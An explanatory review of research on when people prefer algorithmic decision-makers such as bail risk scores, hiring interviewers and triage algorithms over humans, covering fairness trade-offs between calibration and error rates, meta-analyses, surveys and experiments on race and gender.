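# Who prefers algorithmic decision-makers to human ones, and whether their trust is warranted

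## What is being compared: decisions, fairness and warranted trust

An algorithmic decision-maker is a rule, statistical score or AI model that makes a decision about a person or supplies the recommendation it is based on. Such systems help courts decide who should wait for trial in jail, parole boards decide who may leave prison early, welfare offices decide which claims to check, and employers decide whom to interview. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment, reports that most criminal justice instruments use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Such an instrument takes a few facts about the person, gives each a weight and adds them up.

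Some people would rather have software than a human official make decisions about them. Researchers call it algorithm appreciation when people prefer an algorithm's judgement or advice to a human's, and algorithm aversion when they prefer the human's even though the algorithm does as well or better. Identifying aversion therefore requires knowing whether the algorithm does at least as well as the human. Bail decisions show why this is hard to know.

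### One arrest, two decision-makers

In four Utah counties, a person under arrest gets a first ruling on release without appearing before anyone. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure, which the researchers studied in a randomised trial. The judge logs into an online system and reads the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account of a paragraph or two, and any criminal history the judge chooses to look up. No lawyer argues for either side. For some defendants the researchers picked at random, the file also contains the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

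The PSA is a set of risk scores, which are numbers estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as miss court or be rearrested. It rates both of those risks from 1 to 6 and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Its inputs are nine facts about age, current charge, criminal record and past court attendance, and anyone can check the arithmetic. In the points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a prior conviction adds one point towards the failure-to-appear score, and one missed hearing in the past two years adds two. A defendant with both, and nothing else on the list, has three points, which convert to a score of 4. A second recent missed hearing would raise the total to five points and the score to 5. A local table then turns the scores into a recommendation about release and bail. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's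 *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the judge need not follow the recommendation and makes the final decision on whether to release or detain the defendant and on what terms.

An override is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, and the Utah judges made many of them. Among defendants whose file included the PSA, 46.1% got cash bail although the tool recommended release without it. Among defendants whose judge never saw the PSA, 52.7% got cash bail although the tool would have recommended release without it. A Utah defendant who wants to go home without paying therefore has a strong reason to prefer the algorithm, because it is more lenient, but that leniency might be a mistake.

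Mistakes in bail decisions are hard to identify because outcomes are seen only for some people, such as those released. This is called the selective labels problem. If a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, the error is never recorded. Imai and colleagues add that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, whereas a sensible decision depends on what bail would change. Some defendants will stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some will be rearrested either way. Bail prevents some of the others from committing a crime and makes the rest more likely to commit one. Two people with the same high score can belong to different types, and a judge cannot tell from the score which type each belongs to.

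### Preferring, trusting, rating and accepting

If the defendant says he would rather have the PSA decide, he might mean that he would choose it if given the choice, that he trusts it, that he thinks it is fair, or that he would accept its decision even if it went against him. Studies often treat these as one attitude, but a person can easily hold one without the others.

In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants earned tokens through luck, effort and talent, then chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the earnings between them and a partner. More than 60% chose the algorithm. Yet participants were slightly more satisfied with the decisions when a human had made them, regardless of the actual redistribution. The study is therefore evidence of algorithm appreciation if we look only at the choice, but of a slight preference for humans if we look only at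 the ratings.

Trust also differs from what people do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. Defendants are ordinarily in this position. A doctor or a judge can ignore an algorithm's advice, but the patient or defendant usually cannot, so their behaviour shows little about their trust and researchers mostly have to ask them about it.

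Survey questions about fairness measure perceived fairness, which is how fair people say a decision or procedure is, rather than how it scores on a formal measure. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, divide these judgements into distributive justice (who gets what), procedural justice (whether the process is consistent, open and impartial) and interactional justice (whether anyone explains the decision and treats the person with respect). The Utah procedure could do well on distributive justice and badly on interactional justice, since the defendant meets nobody. Statistical audits measure how outcomes are distributed and provide little information about respect.

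Some researchers keep the ratings separate, but many do not. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated an algorithm's fairness, its objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it on separate scales. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an earlier review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found no standard tasks or measures and some studies that left out elements of trust. One such element is vulnerability. A respondent who risks nothing has an opinion about the algorithm, but that opinion may not resemble the trust of someone in jail whose case it affects. A survey figure for "trust" and an experimental figure for "fairness" therefore should not be averaged together.

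### Noise, bias, disparity, discrimination

People who prefer algorithms often say that humans are inconsistent or that humans are prejudiced. The first complaint is about noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on like cases, whether they are made by different people or by the same person. The second is about bias, which is error that leans in one direction. If 100 defendants have identical files and should all be released, a court is noisy when one judge releases 90 of them and another releases 50. A single judge who would release 90 on Monday and 50 on Friday is noisy too. A fixed points table avoids this because it gives identical inputs identical scores, but it can still make the same error about all 100 defendants.

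Some of the variation between judges has a rationale. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a strict judge may prefer jailing some harmless people to releasing more dangerous ones. Each judge could then be perfectly consistent, but if judges are assigned by chance, the variation is still noise to the defendant, because his outcome can depend on which judge he gets.

Assessing a charge of prejudice requires distinguishing disparity from discrimination. A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Discrimination is different treatment of people who are alike in the respects that should determine the decision. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) separates the two for New York City, where judges released White defendants more often than Black ones. About two-thirds of the gap remained between defendants who posed the same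 risk of misconduct, so that portion is discrimination under this definition. The other third reflected racial differences in that risk, according to a summary of the study, *Measuring racial discrimination in bail decisions*.

A rule that ignores race can still discriminate. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the example of an employer who applies the same race-neutral rule to every applicant's criminal record. If the police discriminated when making arrests, equally qualified applicants will have unequal records, and the employer's rule will carry that discrimination into hiring. The PSA adds points for prior convictions, so it could pass on earlier discrimination in the same way.

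Ignoring a characteristic can itself make a score unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) observe in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women usually pose a smaller risk of later violence than men with comparable records. A score that leaves out sex therefore tends to overstate women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women for this reason.

### Why one score can be fair and unfair at once

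Of the several measures auditors can use to check a risk score for discrimination, two matter most here. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged as likely to do the predicted thing, among those who would not have done it. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same actual rate of the outcome in every group. Equal false positive rates across groups and calibration both seem like minimum conditions of fairness. A harmless person should not face a higher risk of a false alarm because of his group, and a score of 4 should indicate the same likelihood of the outcome whichever group he belongs to.

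In general a score cannot satisfy both, as an example with two groups of 1,000 people shows. Half of group A would reoffend, and a quarter of group B would. An algorithm flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| People who would not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
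| Of these, flagged | 200 | 100 |
| All flagged people | 500 | 250 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% |

The algorithm is equally good at catching reoffenders in both groups, and a flag is equally strong evidence in both. Yet a harmless member of group A is three times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B. Nobody put a thumb on the scale. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind the result, which in slightly different notation is

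$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

Here *FPR* is the false positive rate and *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who would reoffend. *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. *TPR*, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the algorithm flags. The formula follows from these definitions. Correctly flagged people make up *p* × *TPR* of the group, and for each of them there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* wrongly flagged people. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p* converts it to a share of those who would not have reoffended. With *PPV* and *TPR* both at 60%, the last two factors in the formula multiply to 0.4 in either group. The first factor is 1 for group A and one-third for group B, so their false positive rates are 40% and 13.3%.

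If PPV and TPR are equal across groups but base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ. Equalising the false positive rates would make PPV or TPR unequal. Suppose a better algorithm lowered group A's false positive rate to 13.3%, the same as group B's, while still catching 60% of group A's reoffenders. About 82% of flagged people in group A would then reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, so a judge who treated all flags alike would treat people with different risks of reoffending the same way.

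The example equalises only the reoffending rate among flagged people, a condition Chouldechova calls predictive parity. Full calibration would also require unflagged people to reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and here the rates are 40% and 13.3%. Meeting that condition too would still leave the false positive rates unequal. If flagged people reoffend at 60% and unflagged people at 10% in both groups, with the same base rates as before, the algorithm must flag 800 people in group A, 320 of them wrongly, and 300 in group B, 120 of them wrongly. The false positive rates are then 64% and 16%.

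Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Calibration within groups, equal average scores for those who go on to reoffend and equal average scores for those who do not can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. They add that this is true whether an algorithm or a system of human decision-makers assigns the scores. Showing that an algorithm's false positive rates differ between groups therefore does not by itself show that it is worse than a judge, because a judge who estimated risk just as well would face the same constraint. The long dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score, grew out of this conflict between standards.

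The choice of fairness standard depends on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. It suggests that missed cases may matter more for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and that calibration suits a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel disagree about detention. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everybody, and they warn that equalising error rates usually means treating some low-risk people as high-risk, or the reverse. Their argument has force, but their paper also shows how little calibration guarantees. A bank could score loan applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit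 history. If applicants of different races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still use it to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

The base rates may also be misleading, because courts seldom observe reoffending itself and rely on arrests instead. If two groups offended equally often, but half of group B's offenders escaped arrest and none of group A's did, the records could show rates of 50% for A and 25% for B, as in the table. A score that matched those records would pass its audit. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this problem is greatest for minor offences such as drug use and smaller for violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider missed court dates a safer measure, since they depend less on where the police choose to look.

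Ordinary people do not seem to insist on equal statistics either. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate cancer-prediction models for two racial groups. When participants had no information about group differences, or saw no differences, they preferred models that were equally accurate for both groups. When they learned that prediction worked better for one group, they tended to rate a model that kept the difference as fairer, though less so if uneven data collection seemed to be the cause. The researchers recruited through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and data-science groups, so the result may not generalize to defendants. Still, it suggests that no single formula captures what respondents mean when they call an algorithm "fair".

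### Three questions about performance

Even once we have a standard, the question "does the algorithm work?" is ambiguous. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi split it into three questions: how well the algorithm predicts, whether it predicts better than the human, and what happens when the human uses it.

How well an algorithm predicts depends only on how its predictions compare with what happens. Raw accuracy is a poor measure even of this. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a program that always answers "no" is right more than 95% of the time, but it is useless because it never identifies anyone who will reoffend.

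Whether the algorithm decides better than the judge is harder to establish, because the two have different information and different aims. The algorithm uses recorded facts such as age and prior charges. The judge may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo, or be affected by a bad night's sleep, and only some of these influences are informative. The judge may also be weighing deterrence or punishment, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may not have been an attempt to predict. The comparison also has a selective labels problem, because we cannot observe how the people the judge jailed would have behaved if released.

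The best remedy for hidden outcomes is a random assignment design, which compares decision-makers who receive similar cases by chance, so that differences in results come from the decision-makers. For example, chance might send similar defendants to a strict judge, who releases 70 in every 100, and to a lenient one, who releases 85. The additional 15 are roughly the people the strict judge would have detained, and their later conduct is on record. This assumes that both judges rank defendants in much the same order. The method also provides no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judge detains, so researchers have to rely on assumptions about them.

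Finding out what happens when judges use the algorithm requires a different experiment, one that varies whether the judge sees the score. The Utah trial did this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that did the same. Answering one of the three questions does not answer the others. A tool may predict tolerably well and still do no better than judges. It may also outperform judges when the two are compared, without improving their decisions in court, because they disregard it or defer to it in the wrong cases.

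Experiments on preferences usually offer people a choice between a human and an algorithm. A Utah defendant, however, can get a judge with or without the PSA, but not the PSA alone. His preference for the algorithm may therefore be sound but concern an option that does not exist.

### Two tests of warranted trust

Trust is warranted when it matches the evidence on how the trusted party treats the person or group concerned, and would change if that evidence changed. A person's trust can meet either condition without meeting the other.

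Trust in an algorithm passes one test if the algorithm treats the person's group better than the human does for the decision in question. In the example of groups A and B, the algorithm wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless people in group A and 13.3% of those in group B. Suppose a judge would detain 50% and 10% of them, respectively. Someone worried about wrongful detention would then be right to prefer the algorithm if they belonged to group A, but not if they belonged to group B. This is true even though the algorithm wrongly flags harmless people in group A three times as often as those in group B. An audit that compares groups under a single decision-maker therefore does not tell defendants how their own group fares under each of the two on offer. The result also may not hold for other comparisons, since the same algorithm could be worse than a parole board or a different judge.

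The other test is whether the belief would change with the evidence. It is adapted from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), who argue that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. For example, a user might trust a model because it has an attractive interface. Expensive projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right. But the user would still trust the model if someone secretly made it much worse, so the trust is not warranted. They propose testing for this by measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again.

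Defendants cannot inspect a model's quality directly, so a test of whether their trust is warranted has to change the evidence they see. One such test is to show a defendant who trusts the algorithm a sound audit in which it does worse than judges for people like him, and see whether he trusts it less. A man who trusts the PSA because it is "just arithmetic" probably won't, since a rigged points table is arithmetic too. His belief may still be true, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such cases by accepting that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The opposite failure is more forgivable. Someone who followed the best available audit, which turned out to be mistaken, held a false belief but would have given it up if he had learned of the mistake.

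Much of what looks like faith in algorithms may be distrust of judges. Jacovi and colleagues extend their account of trust to distrust, which is warranted only if actual untrustworthiness causes it. A defendant's expectation that judges will be prejudiced can be true or false for his group and his court, and better evidence should be able to change it.

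## How many people prefer an algorithm, and for which decisions

On average, people rate human decision-makers somewhat more favourably than algorithmic ones, but a large minority leans towards the algorithm. When thousands of job applicants in the Philippines could choose between a human and an AI interviewer, more than three-quarters chose the AI. Results vary this much partly because studies cover different decisions and partly because researchers ask about them in different ways.

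Two papers shaped much of the modern debate. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the first, by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's. The second, by Logg and colleagues (2019), found that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from other people. Both findings can be true, since someone could trust an algorithm's advice at first and abandon it after a mistake. Both papers concern whose judgement people rely on to estimate or predict something, and someone who would trust an algorithm to forecast sales might not want one to set his bail.

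### What the pooled experiments found

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give the best estimate of the average preference. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies compared reactions to AI with reactions to humans in 93 situations, including cancer diagnosis. According to MIT Sloan, raters scored each situation on how capable AI seems and how much the task calls for personal treatment.

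People favoured AI only where the coders rated it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. The average effect was *d* = 0.27 in those situations and −0.50 in all others. *d* is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and a negative value means that people favoured the human. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of −0.50 means that a random person rating the human would give a higher mark than a random person rating the AI about 64% of the time. At 0.27, the AI would get the higher mark about 58% of the time.

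The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the average for each combination of the two ratings, here with eight outliers removed:

| | Personal treatment not needed | Personal treatment needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The top right cell matters most for courts and welfare offices. A defendant who thinks his case needs individual attention may not accept an algorithm even if it has been shown to outperform judges. The average in that cell comes from only 14 samples, fewer than in any other cell. Results also vary widely within each cell. For tasks that seem ideal for AI, the 80% prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study of such a task could find a slight preference for humans.

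MIT cites fraud detection as a task where people tend to favour AI, and job interviews as one where they resist it. A welfare office's search for false claims is harder to classify, because a taxpayer may see it as sorting a large dataset, while a claimant under suspicion may want a person to look at her circumstances.

Qin and colleagues also rated the situations by how analytical or emotional they were, but no combination of these ratings predicted appreciation. This gives little support to the common idea that people accept machines for logical tasks and reject them for emotional ones. Appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high education and internet use.

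The analysis uses coders' ratings in place of participants' own beliefs, so it explains differences between situations better than differences between people. Many of the pooled studies are also about restaurant service, clothing recommendations, news articles or self-driving vehicles, rather than decisions that involve judging people. The same is true of *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis about consumers that found a weaker average aversion of −0.21 in 440 results from 76,142 participants.

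People react negatively, on average, to algorithmic decisions about employees and job applicants. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 365 results from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. People thought algorithmic decisions were less fair than human ones and trusted them less. They also found employers who used algorithms less attractive and were less inclined to pursue a job with them. Reactions depended on whether people were subject to the algorithm's decision or worked with the algorithm, and on whether it decided alone or supported a human. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, describes a similar pattern across domains. The public tends to support AI that adds to human abilities and to be more sceptical of AI that seems to replace human judgement or threaten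 civil liberties.

Only three of the 53 personnel studies were field experiments. In a typical study, participants read about a job application, and the groups differed only in whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision. Participants therefore reacted to the idea of an algorithm, with no waiting time, cost or experience of a real process to weigh against it.

### Prison, mortgages, hiring and insurance

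*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States to find out whether people object more to algorithms in some decisions than in others. Each participant read about one of four decisions and rated how acceptable a human and an algorithm would each be as the decision-maker, on a five-point scale. The table gives the percentage who rated each decision-maker at least somewhat acceptable.

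| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 12.8 |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% | 26.3 |
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% | 31.5 |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% | 1 |

Participants significantly preferred the human for every decision except insurance, where the gap nearly disappeared because far fewer people accepted the human. Acceptance of the algorithm was only about two points higher for insurance than for mortgages. Across the four decisions, acceptance of the human varied by 30 points and acceptance of the algorithm by 15. How well an algorithm compares therefore depends heavily on what people think of the human they would otherwise face. Some participants worried, for example, that staff handling insurance and mortgages would be under pressure to meet quotas.

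In the prison scenario, neither decision-maker was acceptable to a majority of participants. The scenario describes a company that decides between a long and a short sentence, and participants wrote about the human assessor as one of its employees. More of them might have accepted a judge in a public hearing. The table doesn't show how many people prefer the algorithm, because someone who accepts both decision-makers counts in both columns.

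The researchers then asked some of the participants what kind of algorithm they would choose if a more accurate one were also less fair. They described bias as favouring brunettes and offered four versions, ranging from one that strongly favoured brunettes but otherwise gave correct results to one that favoured nobody but gave highly incorrect results. The share choosing one of the two more accurate versions was 80% for prison, 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. In the prison scenario, 45% chose the most biased version.

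This does not show that most people don't mind biased algorithms. Hair colour is a mild stand-in for race or sex, and Bosri and colleagues deliberately used the word "favouring" rather than a more negative term, acknowledging that other wording might produce different answers. The least biased version was also so inaccurate that it would have treated many people unfairly in another way, and participants often regarded an unfair result as an inaccurate one. Participants were more willing to choose fairness over privacy than over accuracy. In the hiring scenario, 76% chose the fairer versions even though an employee would then be more likely to discover whose sensitive data had trained the algorithm. In the prison scenario, 63% chose the fairer versions.

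### How the wording and the terms change the answer

The Bosri survey asked whether each decision-maker was acceptable. In 2023, The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* instead asked 2,002 Americans about their preference, and 43% said they would rather have an AI judge than a human if they ever had a case in court. Respondents had to imagine what the AI would decide, how accurate it would be and whether anyone could appeal.

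The same survey asked about bias in the courts, and 79% agreed that courts do not provide equal justice. If those questions came first, they would have reminded respondents of what they dislike about judges just before the survey offered an alternative. Since 59% agreed that AI could provide more equitable sentences, at least 16% of respondents believed this but did not say they would prefer an AI judge.

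The name given to a system can matter too. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, which summarises consumer research by Zehnle and colleagues, reports that responses depend on how AI is labelled and used, and that many people hesitate when it moves from helping to deciding. "AI judge" suggests a machine that decides, while a respondent asked about a "risk assessment" might picture a form that a judge reads, which is closer to how American courts use such tools.

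Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, varied the terms of the choice directly. They gave 3,971 US online workers one of four imaginary decisions and assigned each person a human or an algorithm at random. After describing the accuracy, speed and price of both, they let respondents switch. Overall, 52.2% ended up choosing the algorithm, but the share depended on the decision:

| Decision | Chose the algorithm |
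|---|---|
| Bank loan | 58.4% |
| Coffee-shop gift card | 56.4% |
| Place in a clinical trial | 50.3% |
| Disputed traffic fine | 44.0% |

Respondents leaned more towards humans when the stakes were higher, except for the bank loan, which they may have seen as a matter of calculation. A pilot version included a criminal prosecution, and the preference for a human did not differ significantly between that case and the traffic case.

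The figure of 52.2% is partly due to the terms the researchers offered, which made the algorithm cheaper or faster for some respondents but never did so for the human. In the traffic case, for example, some respondents would pay $200 if they lost before the algorithm and $300 if they lost before the judge. When both error rates were unknown, 65% chose the human if price and speed were equal, and 65% chose the algorithm if it was faster or cheaper.

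Uncertainty about accuracy does not fully explain the initial preference for humans. Even knowing that both decision-makers made few errors, 60% chose the human when other terms were equal. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, though it is mild if a modest saving can reverse it.

When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74% of respondents chose the more accurate one. But when the human was accurate and the algorithm error-prone, the share choosing the algorithm rose from 17% at equal prices to 34% when it offered better terms. Those terms applied only if the decision went the respondent's way, so the extra respondents were gambling on a bigger payoff, and their choice is poor evidence that they trusted the algorithm.

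Most people also kept the type of decision-maker they started with, including 62% of those who began with an algorithm and 58% of those who began with a human. A court that assigned everyone an algorithm and offered a human on request would probably record more support for algorithms than a court that did the reverse.

The judge in the traffic scenario was also a less attractive option than many people would picture, because the judge, like the algorithm, would only review the papers. Respondents therefore gave up no hearing by choosing the algorithm. The Utah defendants are in much the same position. The 44% who chose the algorithm in the traffic scenario is close to the Harris Poll's 43%, but probably by coincidence. When the algorithm was no faster than the judge, only 40% chose it.

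### Ratings and real choices

The loans and fines in that survey were imaginary. Real consequences could make people warier of algorithms or more willing to use them, and the meta-analyses provide mixed evidence. Zehnle and colleagues report that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, which suggests that imaginary scenarios exaggerate aversion. However, Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of algorithms was stronger in what people said than in what they did. Both findings could be right, because measuring behaviour is only one way to make a study realistic. Evidence on behaviour is also scarce, since only 67 of the 440 results in the consumer meta-analysis were based on it.

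Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, so real jobs were at stake. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI that interviews by voice, or a choice between the two. Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI.

Applicants knew that a human recruiter reviewed every interview and decided whether to offer a job, so they were choosing only who would question them. Some people would consider the difference between interviewing and deciding essential. One participant in the Bosri survey wrote that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision".

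Convenience probably explains much of the AI's popularity. Applicants could speak to it at any time, including straight after receiving the invitation, but usually had to wait longer for a human interview. Among people who applied in person at a recruitment office, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely. How the firm asked may have contributed to this difference. Recruiters asked in-person applicants which interviewer they wanted, while the AI phoned remote applicants who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked for their choice.

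General attitudes to AI seem to have mattered less. In a survey of applicants who had the choice, 77% of those who expected AI to affect them positively had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively.

Applicants may also choose the interviewer they think will make them look better, as Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* argues. Those who chose the AI went on to score slightly lower on tests of language and analytical skill. Their language scores averaged 3.14 out of 6, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. Someone who expects to do badly in front of a recruiter can prefer the AI without believing it is fairer. In a model based on the paper's experiment, employers who treat the choice as information about ability hire more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than they would if the firm assigned interviewers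 at random.

In the same experiment, about 22% of applicants who could choose wanted a human interviewer, but only 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. Most people who would rather have a human will apparently put up with an AI when a job depends on it, so a low refusal rate in a welfare office or a court would be weak evidence that people approve of the AI.

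Applicants interviewed by the AI rated their interviews about as fair as applicants interviewed by a human did, but found the conversation less natural. Moritz and colleagues got a less favorable result for AI, mostly from imaginary scenarios. Experience of a working system may explain part of the difference, but the fact that a human recruiter made the final decision in both groups may also explain part of it. The survey also had a completion rate of only 14%. Chugunova and Luhan's redistribution experiment showed a similar gap between choices and ratings.

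On average, applicants did better with the AI. Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants the researchers assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position there after the study. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel link the result to more consistent interviews, which gave recruiters more of the information they needed and less noise. When the researchers asked the firm's recruiters to predict the effect on job offers, only 15% thought the AI would increase them. Applicants are unlikely to have predicted this better, so most of those who chose the AI probably did so for other reasons and improved their chances by luck.

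## Which groups lean towards algorithms

A common explanation of algorithm appreciation is that people prefer a machine when they expect a human to be prejudiced. In a University of New Hampshire article (2025), researcher Yunshil Cha says that in earlier studies of hospital triage and hiring, people tended to prefer AI when they believed racial or gender bias could influence the human. If so, groups that face more discrimination should lean towards algorithms.

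Some groups lean towards algorithms, but mostly in experiments that mention inequality or reveal that the human decision-maker belongs to another group. Without these cues, Black and White Americans answer almost identically in the best-known experiments. In welfare, people affected by the decisions are warier of AI than everyone else.

### Race, with and without a reminder of inequality

*Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 2,819 participants, run during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the largest, 1,060 Americans, about half Black and half White, imagined having severe shortness of breath and choosing between two hospitals that were running low on supplies. A doctor decided which patients got priority at one hospital, and an algorithm decided at the other. Participants rated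 their preference from 1 (definitely the doctor's hospital) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's).

About half of the participants first read a reminder of racial inequality. According to the reminder, African Americans made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths, and there was some evidence that white doctors tend to under-diagnose African American patients. The researchers repeated this experiment with 483 people in June 2020. In November, they asked another 860 people to choose one hospital outright, after a reminder that gave death rates but did not mention doctors.

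| Experiment | Black, no reminder | Black, reminder | White, no reminder | White, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, scale of 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.09 | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| June 2020, same scale | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| November 2020, share choosing the algorithm | 21.0% | 32.8% | 16.7% | 20.4% |

In November, the "Black" columns also include Latino and Indigenous participants.

Without the reminder, both groups clearly preferred the doctor, with no racial gap in May or June and a four-point gap in November that could easily be chance. In May the reminder moved Black participants about three times as far as White ones, but only to 3.09, the middle of the scale, so on average they preferred neither the doctor nor the algorithm. In November, two-thirds of the Black, Latino and Indigenous participants who read the reminder still chose the doctor.

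The racial difference in the reminder's effect is also less certain than it appears from the May figures, because it was smaller and not statistically significant in both later experiments. Even the reminder's overall effect narrowly missed significance in those two experiments when Bigman and colleagues put back the people they had excluded, for example for failing a comprehension check. This suggests that the effect is modest, but it isn't a serious objection, because people who haven't taken in a reminder can hardly respond to it.

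Bigman and colleagues ran the June experiment a month after the murder of George Floyd, when racism dominated American news, yet Black participants who did not read the reminder still averaged 2.05. General awareness of racism was apparently not enough to make them want an algorithm to decide on their treatment. Those who read the reminder responded to specific information about COVID-19 and doctors, which they saw just before the researchers offered an alternative to a doctor.

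Bigman and colleagues suspected that the reminder weakened people's respect for doctors' authority. In the June experiment they asked participants whether, for example, patients should obey a doctor they disagree with. Black participants who read the reminder scored lower on this measure than those who did not (3.05 compared with 3.34 out of 5), while White participants' scores barely changed. But the loss of authority accounted for only about a tenth of the reminder's effect on Black participants' preferences. They also tested whether lower trust in physicians explained the effect, and found no significant result. The reminder does change preferences, but it is still unclear whether it does so by making people expect prejudice from their own doctor.

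The remaining experiment, with 416 university students in Singapore, adds to this doubt. The reminder described the crowded dormitories of low-paid migrant workers, who made up over 95% of the country's confirmed cases. After reading it, students who placed themselves relatively low on a ladder of social standing leaned more towards the algorithm, while those who placed themselves high did not. None of the students were among these workers, and the inequality was in who caught the disease, which no triage system could change, so the students may have been reacting to unfairness in general.

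All four reminders also described inequality without mentioning algorithms' own record. Bigman and colleagues note in their introduction that an algorithm for choosing patients for special care had systematically under-diagnosed Black people, but participants did not read this. Their shift towards the algorithm therefore shows how people respond to bad news about only one of the two options. People who heard bad news about both might respond differently.

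### Who the human is

If people choose algorithms to escape prejudice, their choice should depend on who the human is. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms*, varied this in three experiments with 1,107 Americans. In one, they told unemployed job seekers that an evaluator would estimate their chances of finding a job within six months. Participants would earn $0.50 if their estimate was higher than another participant's. They could choose an algorithm or a human research assistant as the evaluator. Some learned that the assistant was a man, and others that the assistant was a woman.

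In the next experiment, participants imagined applying for their dream job at a company that let applicants choose who would assess them. The table gives the share who chose the algorithm in each experiment.

| | Human evaluator is a man | Human evaluator is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed women, real bonus | 66% | 39% |
| Unemployed men, real bonus | 60% | 71% |
| Women, imagined job | 46% | 25% |
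| Men, imagined job | 26% | 36% |

Women were much more likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was a man. In the remaining experiment, women imagined applying for a new role within their own company. They leaned half a point further towards the algorithm, on a seven-point scale, when the human resources manager was a man. They also tended to rate the algorithm as slightly more objective than a male manager and slightly less objective than a female one, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

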